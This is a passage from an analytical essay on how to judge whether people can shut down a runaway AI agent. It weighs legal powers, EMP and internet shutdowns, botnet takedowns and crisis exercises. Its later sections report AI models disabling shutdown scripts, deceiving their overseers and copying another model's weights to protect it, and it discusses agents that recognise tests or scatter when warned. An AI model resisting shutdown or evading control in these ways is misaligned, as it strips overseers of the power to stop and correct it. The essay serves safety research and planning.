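Barnett and Scher take a position between assuming universal agreement and accepting politics as it is. They want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt dangerous AI development and deployment on demand. They concede that there may be no consensus on whether to halt, but think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to. Malo Bourgon, from the same research institute, made a similar case to Canadian parliamentarians in testimony published by openparliament.ca, saying that the political will was missing but that the world should build the capability in case that will emerged.

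An assessor can borrow Barnett and Scher's assumption, although they are concerned with AI development around the world and not with one runaway agent. The actor is then a government that has decided to act but has only its present laws, staff and records. In the invented case, the government might find that no law lets it order the cloud companies to close accounts, or that nobody knows who may approve a break-in abroad. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a shutdown plan must identify in advance who can authorise the action.

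Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control concerns whether people can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. A rule that a model must never resist shutdown, such as the one in Microsoft's draft code of conduct, helps only with technical control and does not settle who can shut the model down or who decides to do it.

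Institutions can also reduce the need to assume that people would be determined to shut the system down. Stock exchanges stop trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance, so nobody has to make the decision during a panic. A government could similarly require cloud companies to suspend an agent as soon as they find an unauthorised copy of it. It would then matter less whether a minister could be talked out of acting, although the agent might still try to persuade people to repeal the rule.

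Perez offers some evidence about which kind of control is missing in practice. Two language models from rival companies independently classified 1,400 incidents from a public database of harms involving AI. After Perez excluded those in which AI was only incidental, 1,213 remained. In all of them, stopping the system was possible at least in principle, but nobody did so in 972. In 340 of the 972, someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. The other 632 lacked either the legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) needed to stop it.

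These figures support the critics of unanimity, but they are less informative about systems like the 40-copy agent. For systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 cases. Even this result is weak evidence about runaway software, because only six of the 30 cases involved software agents and most of the others involved vehicles or robots. The classification also required a lot of judgement. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in only about 60 per cent of incidents on whether a stop was feasible.

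Naming the actor does not settle what it has lost control of. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to a level of goals as well as to a particular person or group. If the home government cannot stop the eight copies abroad but can block everything they try to do to its citizens, it has failed at a lower-level goal and kept control of a more important one. Conversely, a government might be able to stop every copy tomorrow but depend on the agent so heavily that it could no longer choose its own economic policy.

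A group can also contain smaller groups with their own goals, so even treating "one state" as the actor assumes some agreement within it. The interior ministry may want to raid the rented servers while the foreign ministry fears a diplomatic crisis. A developer's security team may want to stop a system that its sales department wants to keep. The assessor can fairly safely treat such a group as a single actor if someone has the authority to settle the disagreement before the deadline. Otherwise, the assessor should include the chance of deadlock in *P*.

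## Which means count, and what counts as success?

If the set *M* of permitted means includes anything people could physically do, then people can shut down almost any AI system. Governments could destroy every data centre and power station on Earth, and any software that depended on them would stop. But if *M* includes only routine steps such as closing an account, people have already lost the ability to shut down ordinary malware. A virus on thousands of home computers has no account to close, and it can survive for years on machines that nobody cleans.

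A workable definition has to limit the means that count to somewhere between routine and unlimited, and state how much damage the shutdown attempt may do. A definition at either extreme doesn't help an official who has to choose between a response plan and prevention, because a response plan looks adequate for any system if unlimited means count, and useless even against a virus if only routine means count.

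### From closing an account to bombing a building

Gruetzemacher sorts emergency measures into three classes by how disruptive they are. Class 0 measures affect a single facility at most. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, for instance by shutting down a cloud region or part of a network. Class 2 measures shut down power and production over wide areas, and could harm billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care. Within each class, an assessor can ask whether a measure is lawful, whether it would work before the deadline, and whether the damage is proportionate.

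Closing an account is the mildest step. Cloud companies' contracts usually let them suspend customers who misuse the service, so in the invented case the companies could lawfully stop the 30 copies on their machines within minutes. Hardly anyone else would suffer, unless the agent was using a real customer's stolen password, in which case the company would have to cut off that customer too.

If a company refuses, a court can order it to act. Courts have helped investigators take down botnets (networks of infected computers). An order usually takes days, although judges can move faster in an emergency. It binds only people within the court's jurisdiction, so no court in the home country could compel whoever rents out the eight servers abroad. A public order might also warn the agent.

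Cutting the power to a data centre affects everyone who uses the building. Disconnecting it from the grid isn't enough, because data centres have backup batteries and generators. Few governments have a clear legal power to order such a shutdown. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed one for Britain in an amendment to a cyber-security bill. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would allow ministers to make regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems that it runs. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. A report to Parliament would be due within seven days.

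The clause would also make such an order quicker to carry out. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and the government would have a secure channel to reach them. If an operator broke these rules, officials could turn the systems off themselves. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation.

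But the clause might not cover the 40-copy agent. It applies to AI systems made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. Nobody has made the agent available to anyone, so an operator's lawyer could argue that the clause doesn't apply, even if the agent were attacking hospitals.

The clause was before the House of Commons on 16 June 2026, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill was still before Parliament in late August, when UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) included new proposals from the House of Lords. An assessor could not have counted this power under *M* for an attempt that summer. Even if Parliament passed the clause, ministers would have to write the regulations before anyone could use the power.

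Disconnecting a network can stop copies from communicating even if nobody has located each one. But it also interrupts payments, hospital systems and anything else that uses the connection, and officials may not know what to disconnect. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises in which officials and analysts played members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had attacked vehicles, drones, and water and power systems. In every exercise, players doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of such machinery. They wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, but had to start from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also asked how emergency measures would affect society, and two groups discussed whether shutdown switches in many kinds of product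 would threaten civil rights.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their view is weak evidence about real AI systems because, in the scenario, the agents had already spread around the world. The exercises are better evidence about the actor's information *I*. If experienced officials would spend the first hours finding out what they could unplug, an assessor shouldn't assume that they would know this at the start.

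Physical destruction is the most severe step. A government can often use emergency powers to seize or destroy equipment on its own territory. Bombing a data centre abroad is generally unlawful unless the other state consents, the attack is in self-defence, or the UN Security Council has authorised it. Destroying a whole building to stop eight rented servers would also be hard to justify unless the agent was extremely dangerous.

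More severe means aren't always more effective. Cutting power and disconnecting networks don't affect the two disks, which are already switched off. Bombing helps only if someone knows where the disks are, so a small search team with a good tip-off would do better than an air force without one.

Proportionality can also conflict with speed. Against a hostile AI system, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating from milder measures to more severe ones, with increasingly senior officials authorising the steps. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where gradual steps give an opponent the chance to back down. But an agent that disperses when a shutdown attempt begins would take the mild steps as a warning. A government could reduce this problem by preparing the severe measures before it uses the mild ones, so that it can take several steps within minutes.

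An assessor can report the mildest means that would bring *P* up to the threshold *p*, rather than answering only yes or no. If *p* is 50 per cent and the aim is to stop all running copies within a month, the home government needs to close the accounts at three cloud companies and break into eight servers, but it doesn't need to cut off anyone's electricity.

### What the United States could do alone

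The most detailed study of extreme means is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organisation RAND. Vermeer examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI system that had spread around the world or was about to. He assumed that officials had already judged the system to be a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to human well-being and to the US government's survival. In the formula, *A* is therefore a single state, *T* is short and *C* is very high.

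#### Electromagnetic pulse

One option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At the standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could be enough to ruin small components. A larger bomb would make little difference because the field strength levels off at around 50,000 volts per metre.

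Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce the field to a tenth, so the same antenna indoors would pick up only about 50 volts. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities, the most likely targets, may be especially well shielded.

A warhead must usually explode less than 100 kilometres up to produce the peak field on the ground. At that height, the area receiving more than 75 per cent of the peak is only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States this strongly would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. A tenth of the world's land is about 15 million square kilometres, which would take

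> 15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and nobody knows how much. An AI system could use the delay to move copies elsewhere.

According to Vermeer, the plan would be viable only under four assumptions:

- The pulse would do enough damage to the electronics that the AI system needs. Shielding and equipment vary so much that the effects are probably unknowable without a real detonation.
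- The United States would have enough suitable warheads and missiles. This is plausible for a short list of data centres, but a global attack would probably need hundreds of detonations.
- The attack would harm the AI system's ability to achieve its aims more than it harmed people's ability to survive.
- No other nuclear power would mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

Vermeer says it may be "extremely unlikely" that all four would hold, especially for a global attack. If officials knew which buildings mattered, they could cut the power there with far less damage. The pulse would also work poorly against the two disks in the invented case. Long cables collect much more of its energy than short wires do, and an unplugged disk isn't connected to a long cable.

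#### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet. The first targets the border gateway protocol, which networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, nearly all of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control almost all of these companies at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. A capable AI system might also find routes through smaller networks.

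A second method targets the domain name system, the directory that converts website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this may be the easier option. However, other computers keep local copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. In that time, an agent could send its weights to about ten new machines. It could also avoid the directory by using numerical addresses.

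The third method is to disconnect the equipment. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But private cables and satellites would keep some of it moving, and Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything in time.

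All three methods could only contain an AI system, since copies would keep running on the disconnected machines. People would then have to organise the search for those copies without the internet.

#### AI tools

Vermeer also considers two kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power so that the rogue system couldn't use it. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into the machines running the rogue system and delete it.

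Both would need advanced hacking skills. Vermeer thinks it reasonable to assume these would be available, because the rogue system would presumably have them too. The vermin would also need to adapt quickly enough to survive the rogue system's attacks. Ideally they would have a kill switch, but the rogue system might find it and use it against them. Without one, people would have released a second self-copying system they might be unable to shut down.

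The hunter would need to be capable enough to win while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects that it may not be possible to have both. Restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it lose. But governments could give the hunter whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power wherever it could.

Vermeer suggests using the methods in layers. AI tools might come first, followed by an internet shutdown, with the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. The order matters because these tools need the network to reach their targets, and a pulse could damage the data centres they run on.

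#### How much the study shows

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. AI tools look the most promising, but they are still highly speculative. The paper therefore recommends preventing such a crisis and making plans with other countries before one begins.

This doesn't prove that nobody could stop an AI system that had spread around the world, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and non-technical ones, such as deterring or persuading the AI system. Vermeer describes these as "likely critical elements" of an overall strategy. The paper also omits missile strikes and microwave weapons because they would be hard to use on a global scale.

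The study suggests that *P* is low for one country with three drastic options and no preparation. It doesn't estimate *P* for a coalition that had rehearsed hundreds of local shutdowns, which might have a much better chance.

### How much damage is acceptable

Vermeer's third assumption about the pulse can serve as a general test for the cost ceiling *C*: an attempt must hurt the AI system more than it hurts people. The test compares what each side could still do afterwards, so a shutdown that killed nobody could still fail it by destroying the communications that people needed for their next move, particularly if the AI system had shielded robots or backup copies.

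That test suits a struggle for survival. For lesser threats, Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of measures becomes justified when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage that the measures would cause. This is a reasonable starting point, but a shutdown can't undo damage that has already happened, so the comparison should use the harm still to come. It should also allow for failure. If *H* is the harm that a successful shutdown would prevent and *K* is the damage that the attempt would do, the attempt is worthwhile on average only if

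> *P* × *H* > *K*

Suppose the 40-copy agent will do $15 billion of damage unless someone stops it, and a regional blackout would cost $10 billion. The blackout seems justified if it is certain to work. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of working, it prevents $7.5 billion of damage on average and isn't worth the cost.

A ceiling that rises with the threat makes sense for deciding whether to act, but it has an odd effect when used to define lost ability. If the agent only sends junk mail, nobody would accept a blackout to stop it, so people might count as having lost the ability to shut it down. If it then starts attacking hospitals, a blackout becomes acceptable, and people would count as having regained the ability because the agent had become more dangerous.

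An assessor can avoid this by calculating *P* at several fixed ceilings, such as $10 million, $10 billion and catastrophic damage, and judging separately which ceiling the threat would justify. An agent that people could stop only at the highest ceiling would resemble what Stix and colleagues call Bounded loss of control.

#### Dependence and other obstacles

The cost of a shutdown can also rise because people come to depend on the system. Dependence is one of six properties that can make a system hard to shut down, and each affects different parts of the formula.

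- **Speed.** The system gains power before people can react, so the deadline *T* is too short.
- **Concealment.** People don't notice its power or its harmful aims, so the actor has poor information *I*.
- **Redundancy.** The system has no single point of failure, so the actor needs enough means *M* to reach every part.
- **Dependence.** Stopping the system damages things that people value, which may push the cost above *C*.
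- **Defence.** The system can respond with weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection, which lowers *P* and may raise the cost.
- **Expansion.** The system copies itself or grows, so an attempt becomes harder at a later *t*.

One of these means can be enough on its own. Developers have commercial reasons to create some of them deliberately, since customers want services that keep working when a machine fails, and a company gains when people can't do without its product. Concealment, defence and uncontrolled copying are more likely to result from mistakes, malicious users or the AI system's own actions. An AI system could therefore become hard to stop through ordinary business success, long before it could resist anyone.

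People who depend on a system also have a reason to prevent its shutdown, because they would lose money or a service. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their sources of revenue. A shutdown would cost the company income, while the public bears most of the risk of keeping the system running, so the company may accept less damage from a shutdown than society would. Compensation like that in Sobel's clause could narrow that gap.

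Governments can reduce the harm a shutdown would cause without changing the AI system. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food supplies, medical supply chains and backup power for a severe shutdown, partly because leaders who expect manageable harm are more likely to order one. If the 40-copy agent ran a city's ambulance dispatch, trained human dispatchers with a separate radio system could keep the harm from shutting it down under the ceiling.

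### What must be true afterwards

A shutdown attempt can stop every running copy without removing the danger. Gruetzemacher warns that if people relax their containment measures before they neutralise the threat, they return to roughly where they started. Almost any AI system would meet the success condition *S* while the power was off everywhere, so an assessor should apply *S* after the emergency measures have ended.

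The invented case shows how much the choice of *S* matters. Suppose the home government is certain to stop the 30 copies at the cloud companies and has a 70 per cent chance of stopping the eight abroad. It has a 25 per cent chance of finding and destroying the two disks within a month. If it doesn't, there is a 40 per cent chance that someone starts a copy from them during the following year. There is also a 20 per cent chance that the agent has built a successor, a different system that would carry on its work. If these chances are independent, *P* is as follows.

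| Success condition | Calculation | *P* |
|---|---|---|
| No copy is running after a month | 0.7 | 70% |
| No copy runs during the following year either | 0.7 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6) | 49% |
| No copy or successor runs during that year | 0.49 × 0.8 | 39% |
| No copy is running after a month and both disks are destroyed | 0.7 × 0.25 | 17.5% |

If *p* is 50 per cent, the government has the ability to shut the agent down only under the first condition. Under the second, the estimate falls one percentage point short, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in these invented figures. In a case this close, an assessor should report the estimate as well as the verdict.

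Requiring the destruction of every stored copy is the safest choice for a system that could cause a catastrophe within hours of restarting. For other systems it may be too strict, because a disk that nobody ever uses does no harm. Full destruction is also very hard to confirm, because investigators who have destroyed two disks can't easily show that there was never a third. A requirement that no copy is running is easier to check, since an active agent uses computing power and usually leaves traces.

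It is unclear whether a successor counts as the same system. If the agent trained a new model with different weights, a search for the old weights would miss it. Carey and Everitt's requirement that subagents stop too suggests that *S* could cover any system that a copy created and that continues the same activity. Without such a rule, a shutdown could count as successful while the agent's replacement kept running.

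Reversing an agent's effects is a different goal from shutting it down. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an agent that spreads malware from a data centre before its operators stop it. The shutdown succeeds, but the malware remains and people still have to repair the damage. If *S* required reversing every effect, any loss of control that caused even one death would be irrecoverable. It is clearer to assess the shutdown and the repair separately.

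The cost ceiling also limits how long people can keep a system contained while they try to neutralise it. Gruetzemacher notes that leaving the containment measures in place indefinitely would reliably neutralise the threat, but considers this unlikely in practice because of the cost. Suppose that the home government blocks all internet traffic to and from the uncooperative country, at a cost of $200 million a day. With a ceiling of $10 billion, it can do this for

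> $10 billion ÷ $200 million = 50 days

That is long enough for a month-long operation against the eight servers. If the disks are somewhere in the same country and take a year to find, the government will have to restore the connection before it finds them.

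## What can be learned without making a real attempt?

The 70 per cent chance of stopping the eight copies abroad is invented, but in a real case an assessor would have to estimate it. Making the attempt would settle the question, but it could be costly or illegal and would show the agent what its opponents can do. Some methods are too dangerous to test, such as the electromagnetic pulse, whose effects Vermeer considers unknowable without a real detonation. Assessors therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, which engineers in one field have used for decades to estimate how hypothetical shutdowns would go.

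### Emergency valves

Chemical plants and oil platforms have emergency shutdown equipment that may sit idle for years. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank. A control system normally regulates how fast the tank fills. As a backup, a separate sensor measures the level, a small computer checks whether it is too high, and a valve closes to stop the flow if it is.

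The valve may have stuck open months ago without anyone noticing, because the plant doesn't use it from day to day. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. It stays hidden until someone tests the valve or the tank starts to overflow. They therefore calculate the average probability of failure on demand, or PFD, which is the chance that the equipment would not work if an emergency came at an arbitrary moment. For a single channel, meaning one chain of equipment with no backup, the standard formula is

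> PFD = (dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval) ÷ 2

If the equipment fails in this way once per million hours and engineers test it every year, or every 8,760 hours, the result is

> 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.00438, or about 0.4 per cent

The formula divides by two to give the average risk between tests. Just after a successful test, the equipment certainly works. The chance that it has since failed rises in almost a straight line to about 0.9 per cent on the day before the next test, so the average is half of that. Lundteigen and Rausand also interpret this average as the share of time the equipment is out of order, which here is about 38 hours a year.

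For a plant whose only permitted means is this one valve, *P* in the general form is 1 minus the PFD, or 99.6 per cent. Engineers reach that figure without overfilling a tank, so the chance that an attempt would succeed can be estimated even if nobody has made it.

Industrial plants can estimate how reliable their valves are because they have many of them. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with two dangerous failures per million hours would pass about 56 yearly tests, on average, before one of them found a failure. The owner of a single valve could therefore test it for decades without learning how reliable it is. A plant with 25 such components can expect to find a failure about every second year, and an industry that pools its records learns the rate much faster. Assessors of runaway AI agents have no comparable records to pool, because few agents have escaped and next year's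 will run on different models.

The tests must also cover the whole system. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, describes a valve that engineers can fully test only every four years, when the plant stops. With only that test, the valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 3.2 per cent. If they also move the valve part of the way every three months, the PFD falls to 1.5 per cent. This partial test reveals some kinds of failure, but not others, such as a valve that won't close completely. Doing it every hour would still leave the PFD at 1.4 per cent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults that the partial test can't find.

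A government preparing to stop the 40-copy agent would have the same problem. It can repeatedly rehearse closing accounts at the three cloud companies, but it can't rehearse the break-in on the actual servers abroad. If the account closures have a 5 per cent chance of failing and monthly rehearsals cut this to 0.1 per cent, the chance of stopping all 38 running copies rises only from 66.5 to 69.9 per cent, because the break-in still has a 30 per cent chance of failing.

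Backups help, but less than people may expect. If either of two valves can stop the flow and they fail independently, the PFD for the pair is about 0.003 per cent. If one failure in ten disables both valves at once, perhaps because they share a power supply, the PFD is 0.046 per cent, about 18 times as high, using Lundteigen and Rausand's method for such common-cause failures. Two ways of shutting down an AI system could share a weakness like this if staff had to log in through the same system to use either.

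All of these calculations assume that the equipment doesn't react to being tested. A valve closes for the same mechanical reasons during a test as in an emergency, so passing the test is good evidence that it will work in an emergency. The valve also has no influence over when the emergency happens. An AI agent could recognise a test and behave differently, and it could also choose when to cause an emergency.

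The second advantage alone makes the average misleading. Suppose an agent can see whether an emergency switch works and is willing to wait until it fails. In the one-channel example, the switch has about a 0.9 per cent chance of failing at some point in a given year, which is twice the PFD. Over ten years, the agent has about an 8 per cent chance of finding the switch broken. If the agent can break the switch itself, the past failure rate is of very little use. The valve engineers' method is therefore most trustworthy for the parts of a shutdown that an agent can neither see nor touch, such as a breaker in a locked room.

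### Botnets

Police and security companies have had to shut down botnets that were spread over many countries and whose owners fought back. Their record is the nearest thing to a history of real attempts.

Conficker began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 and spread to millions of them. Every day, each infected machine calculated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions, so its creators had to register only one of them to regain contact. Security researchers worked out the same lists and registered the addresses first. In February 2009, Microsoft announced a coalition of companies, researchers and internet registries to do this systematically. No court or government had ordered this, and it depended on the registries' goodwill.

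Within weeks, the authors released a version that drew on 50,000 addresses a day in more than 100 domains, many of them country domains. It could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. The coalition persuaded registries around the world to block the addresses, but in April some machines received an update directly from other infected machines. The authors eventually abandoned the network, but *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later, and no visible effect from national clean-up campaigns.

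GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, appeared in 2011 and infected between 500,000 and a million computers. The infected computers relayed commands to one another, so the police had no single server to seize. In early 2013, private researchers redirected most of the network to their own computers, but they had overlooked a backup channel, and the operator used it to take the network back.

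The successful attempt came in mid-2014. The FBI, Europol, Britain's National Crime Agency and several other police forces worked with security companies, and a federal court in Pittsburgh authorised the Americans to redirect the infected machines to a substitute server. About six weeks later, the US Department of Justice reported that all or nearly all of the active machines were communicating only with that server. But the number of infected machines had fallen by just 31 per cent. Police had not caught the alleged operator, who was in Russia, and by July someone was spreading a new version built from the old code.

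Emotet's operators sold other criminals access to the computers they had infected. German police began investigating in August 2018. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries, each using its own legal powers, took over the several hundred servers that controlled the network. Europol and Eurojust coordinated the operation. The authorities then used Emotet's update system to send infected machines a version that removed itself on 25 April. In November 2021, Emotet was spreading again, with help from another botnet, TrickBot.

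How successful these takedowns look depends heavily on the success condition *S*. The Emotet operation succeeded if *S* requires that the operators have lost their network a month later, but failed if *S* requires that nobody run the same malware or a successor during the following year. Conficker's opponents contained it for years but never came close to removing every copy.

Botnet takedowns also show that the length of an attempt depends on when it is counted as starting. The police took over Emotet's servers in a few days, but only after 29 months of preparation, much of it spent working out how the network was structured. If the attempt began with the first phone call, it took more than two years. An actor that already knows a network's structure can meet a one-month deadline *T* that one that still has to work it out would miss. Somebody chose to attack these botnets, so, like any record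 of past attempts, they may make the remaining ones look easier to stop than they are.

An AI system that needs large computers is only partly like a botnet. Malware is usually small enough to run unnoticed on a home computer. Running a leading AI model takes several expensive chips, so far fewer machines could host it. Whoever pays for those machines may also notice them doing work that nobody ordered. Investigators looking for the 40-copy agent could start with lists of who owns suitable hardware, whereas Conficker could have been on almost any unpatched Windows computer. The investigators' advantage shrinks as smaller models become more capable.

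The agent is harder to stop in another respect. The three takedowns worked mainly by cutting infected machines off from the people who gave the orders, after which most of the machines did little harm. A complete copy of an AI agent makes its own decisions, so it would keep working after losing contact with the other copies. Cutting off communication would work much better against an agent whose copies were only small programs that sent their questions to a model at an AI company, because the company could disable all of them by closing one account.

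The opponents also differ. Conficker's creators took weeks to answer the coalition's first moves, while an agent could respond in minutes. But Emotet's operators could rebuild their network because the takedown left most of them free, with their skills and business contacts. If a government destroyed every copy of an agent and its weights, there might be nobody left to rebuild it. The two disks in the invented case matter so much because someone could use them to rebuild the agent, as the operators rebuilt Emotet.

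An assessor can reasonably use botnets to estimate how long it takes to coordinate companies and governments, and how likely someone is to restart a system that the authorities have stopped. But botnets are a poor guide to whether a particular technical measure would work.

### Crisis exercises

Officials have to decide on a shutdown before anyone can carry it out. The RAND exercises were designed to study that decision, and players in them doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown. Smith and colleagues published the results of the four runs in October 2025.

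Each run lasted two hours, needed no preparation and had between 11 and 14 players. Of the 50 players in total, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. One player led the discussion as the National Security Advisor, and the others had to recommend a course of action to the president.

In the first of two turns, the players learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that similar attacks had happened around the world. They didn't know who was responsible. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through the world's computers and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

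In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. According to Smith and colleagues, the players regarded an attack by China as an act of war, which called for a forceful response and for measures to stop China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread further. The government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

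The players found some measures that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But when they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive and disruptive action.

This matters for the general form because a wrong guess about the culprit can change the actor *A*. A government that blames a rival state for the 40-copy agent's activities will not ask that state to join a coalition, and it may spend its best days preparing for a different conflict. Suppose that it takes a week to find out the truth, as in RAND's story, and that the eight copies abroad have become eighty by then. If the government has a 70 per cent chance of stopping each group of eight, and the ten results are independent,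 its chance of stopping all of them is

> 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, or about 3 per cent

Because of the week of confusion, the government would have lost its ability to shut the agent down, although its equipment and legal powers had not changed.

Exercises can also reveal obstacles that don't appear in any inventory of the means of shutdown. In one run, players realised that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials needed to organise a response. In all four runs, players wished the United States already had a private channel to the Chinese government for discussing a rogue AI.

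An exercise like this can't estimate *P*, because it ends with the players recommending actions and nobody works out whether a shutdown would succeed. Officials with real lives at stake might argue for longer than two hours, or decide faster. Four runs with different mixes of people are too few to show how often a government would blame the wrong party.

Repeated runs could provide firmer evidence if the designers changed one thing at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest letting players in future runs analyse and attribute the attack quickly. That would be close to an intervention on the actor's information *I*. If groups with this ability consistently reached a workable plan sooner than groups without it, an assessor would have some idea of the benefit of better information. To learn about the agent's responses as well, the designers could have an opposing team play the agent, though the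 team could only make moves it was able to imagine.

### Models that resist an easy shutdown

In laboratory tests, researchers can replace the imaginary agent with a real AI model. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known such tests in 2025. A model worked through a series of simple maths problems on a test computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the computer down. The model had enough access to change the script.

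In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow itself to be shut down, it still disabled the script in 7 of 100. In a later paper, Palisade found that some other models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs in some versions of the test.

o3 had been told to finish the problems and the shutdown got in the way, so the results don't show that it wanted to survive. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with instructions that clearly put allowing the shutdown ahead of the maths, the resistance disappeared. For a shutdown definition, the model's motive matters less than whether it would also resist in other situations, and resistance that clearer instructions can remove may not appear in many of them. It is still a concern,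 because the instructions in a real emergency may not be clear.

A bigger gap between these experiments and the counterfactual definition is that the experiments test whether a model goes along with an easy shutdown, not whether a determined attempt would succeed. Palisade's researchers could have ended any run by closing the test environment from outside, and OpenAI could have stopped o3 on its servers. The researchers could almost certainly have stopped the model even in the 79 runs where it disabled the script.

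Conversely, suppose that the 40-copy agent obeys every stop order it receives, but whoever rents the eight servers abroad blocks all messages from outside. The agent would comply in every laboratory test, but the home government would still have to break in to stop it. The low rates of non-compliance that Biyani and colleagues found in more recent models are therefore encouraging evidence about a plain request, the mildest means in *M*, but little evidence about whether people could stop an agent when a request isn't enough.

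Experiments can improve an estimate of *P* less directly, by showing what a model does when it notices that a shutdown is coming. A model that edits a script in such a test might copy itself elsewhere if it had the access and the time. An assessor who sees such an edit should give more weight to the possibility that an announced shutdown would make the agent disperse, and should look for a plan that gives it less warning.

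*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a later experiment at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses. Researchers gave seven models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. All seven acted to protect the other model. Their methods included deception, disabling the shutdown mechanism and copying the other model's weights elsewhere. The researchers don't know why the models did this, but suggest that they may be imitating patterns in human writing or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

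A government that used AI assistants to hunt for the 40 copies would need to know about this, because it bears on *q*, the probability that the assistants are compromised. Assistants that protected other AI systems without being told to would be compromised even if nobody had tampered with them. Testers could estimate *q* roughly by planting a known number of copies and having the assistants search for them, as long as the assistants didn't recognize the search as a test.

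### The July 2026 incident

The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a real case in which published dates show how long it took to find out what was happening. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents began to coordinate on 8 July and turned to Hugging Face on 11 July, and their activity declined over the next two days.

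OpenAI learned only afterwards that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. That was 12 days after the agents had begun to coordinate and nine days after they had begun targeting Hugging Face.

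Those dates give a detection time but no time for deliberately shutting the agents down. Activity on the agents' message board fell as their runs ended, and METR does not know why so many runs ended early on 12 July. An assessor can't count this as a successful or failed shutdown attempt by OpenAI, because the company did not yet know there was anything to shut down.

OpenAI may well have been able to shut the agents down the whole time. They were running in the company's own test environment, and on 9 July its staff could presumably have ended every test there without knowing which agents were misbehaving. The staff had no reason to do so, because nobody at the company knew that a shutdown was needed. A counterfactual definition assumes that someone makes the attempt, so it would still count the ability as intact. That isn't a mistake in the definition, but an assessor has to either report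 the likely detection time separately or start the clock when the agent begins to act and include the wait in *T*.

A single incident is weak evidence about the next one. The delay could be shorter at a company that expects trouble, and much longer for agents that run on someone else's machines and hide more carefully.

### Drills that the agent recognises

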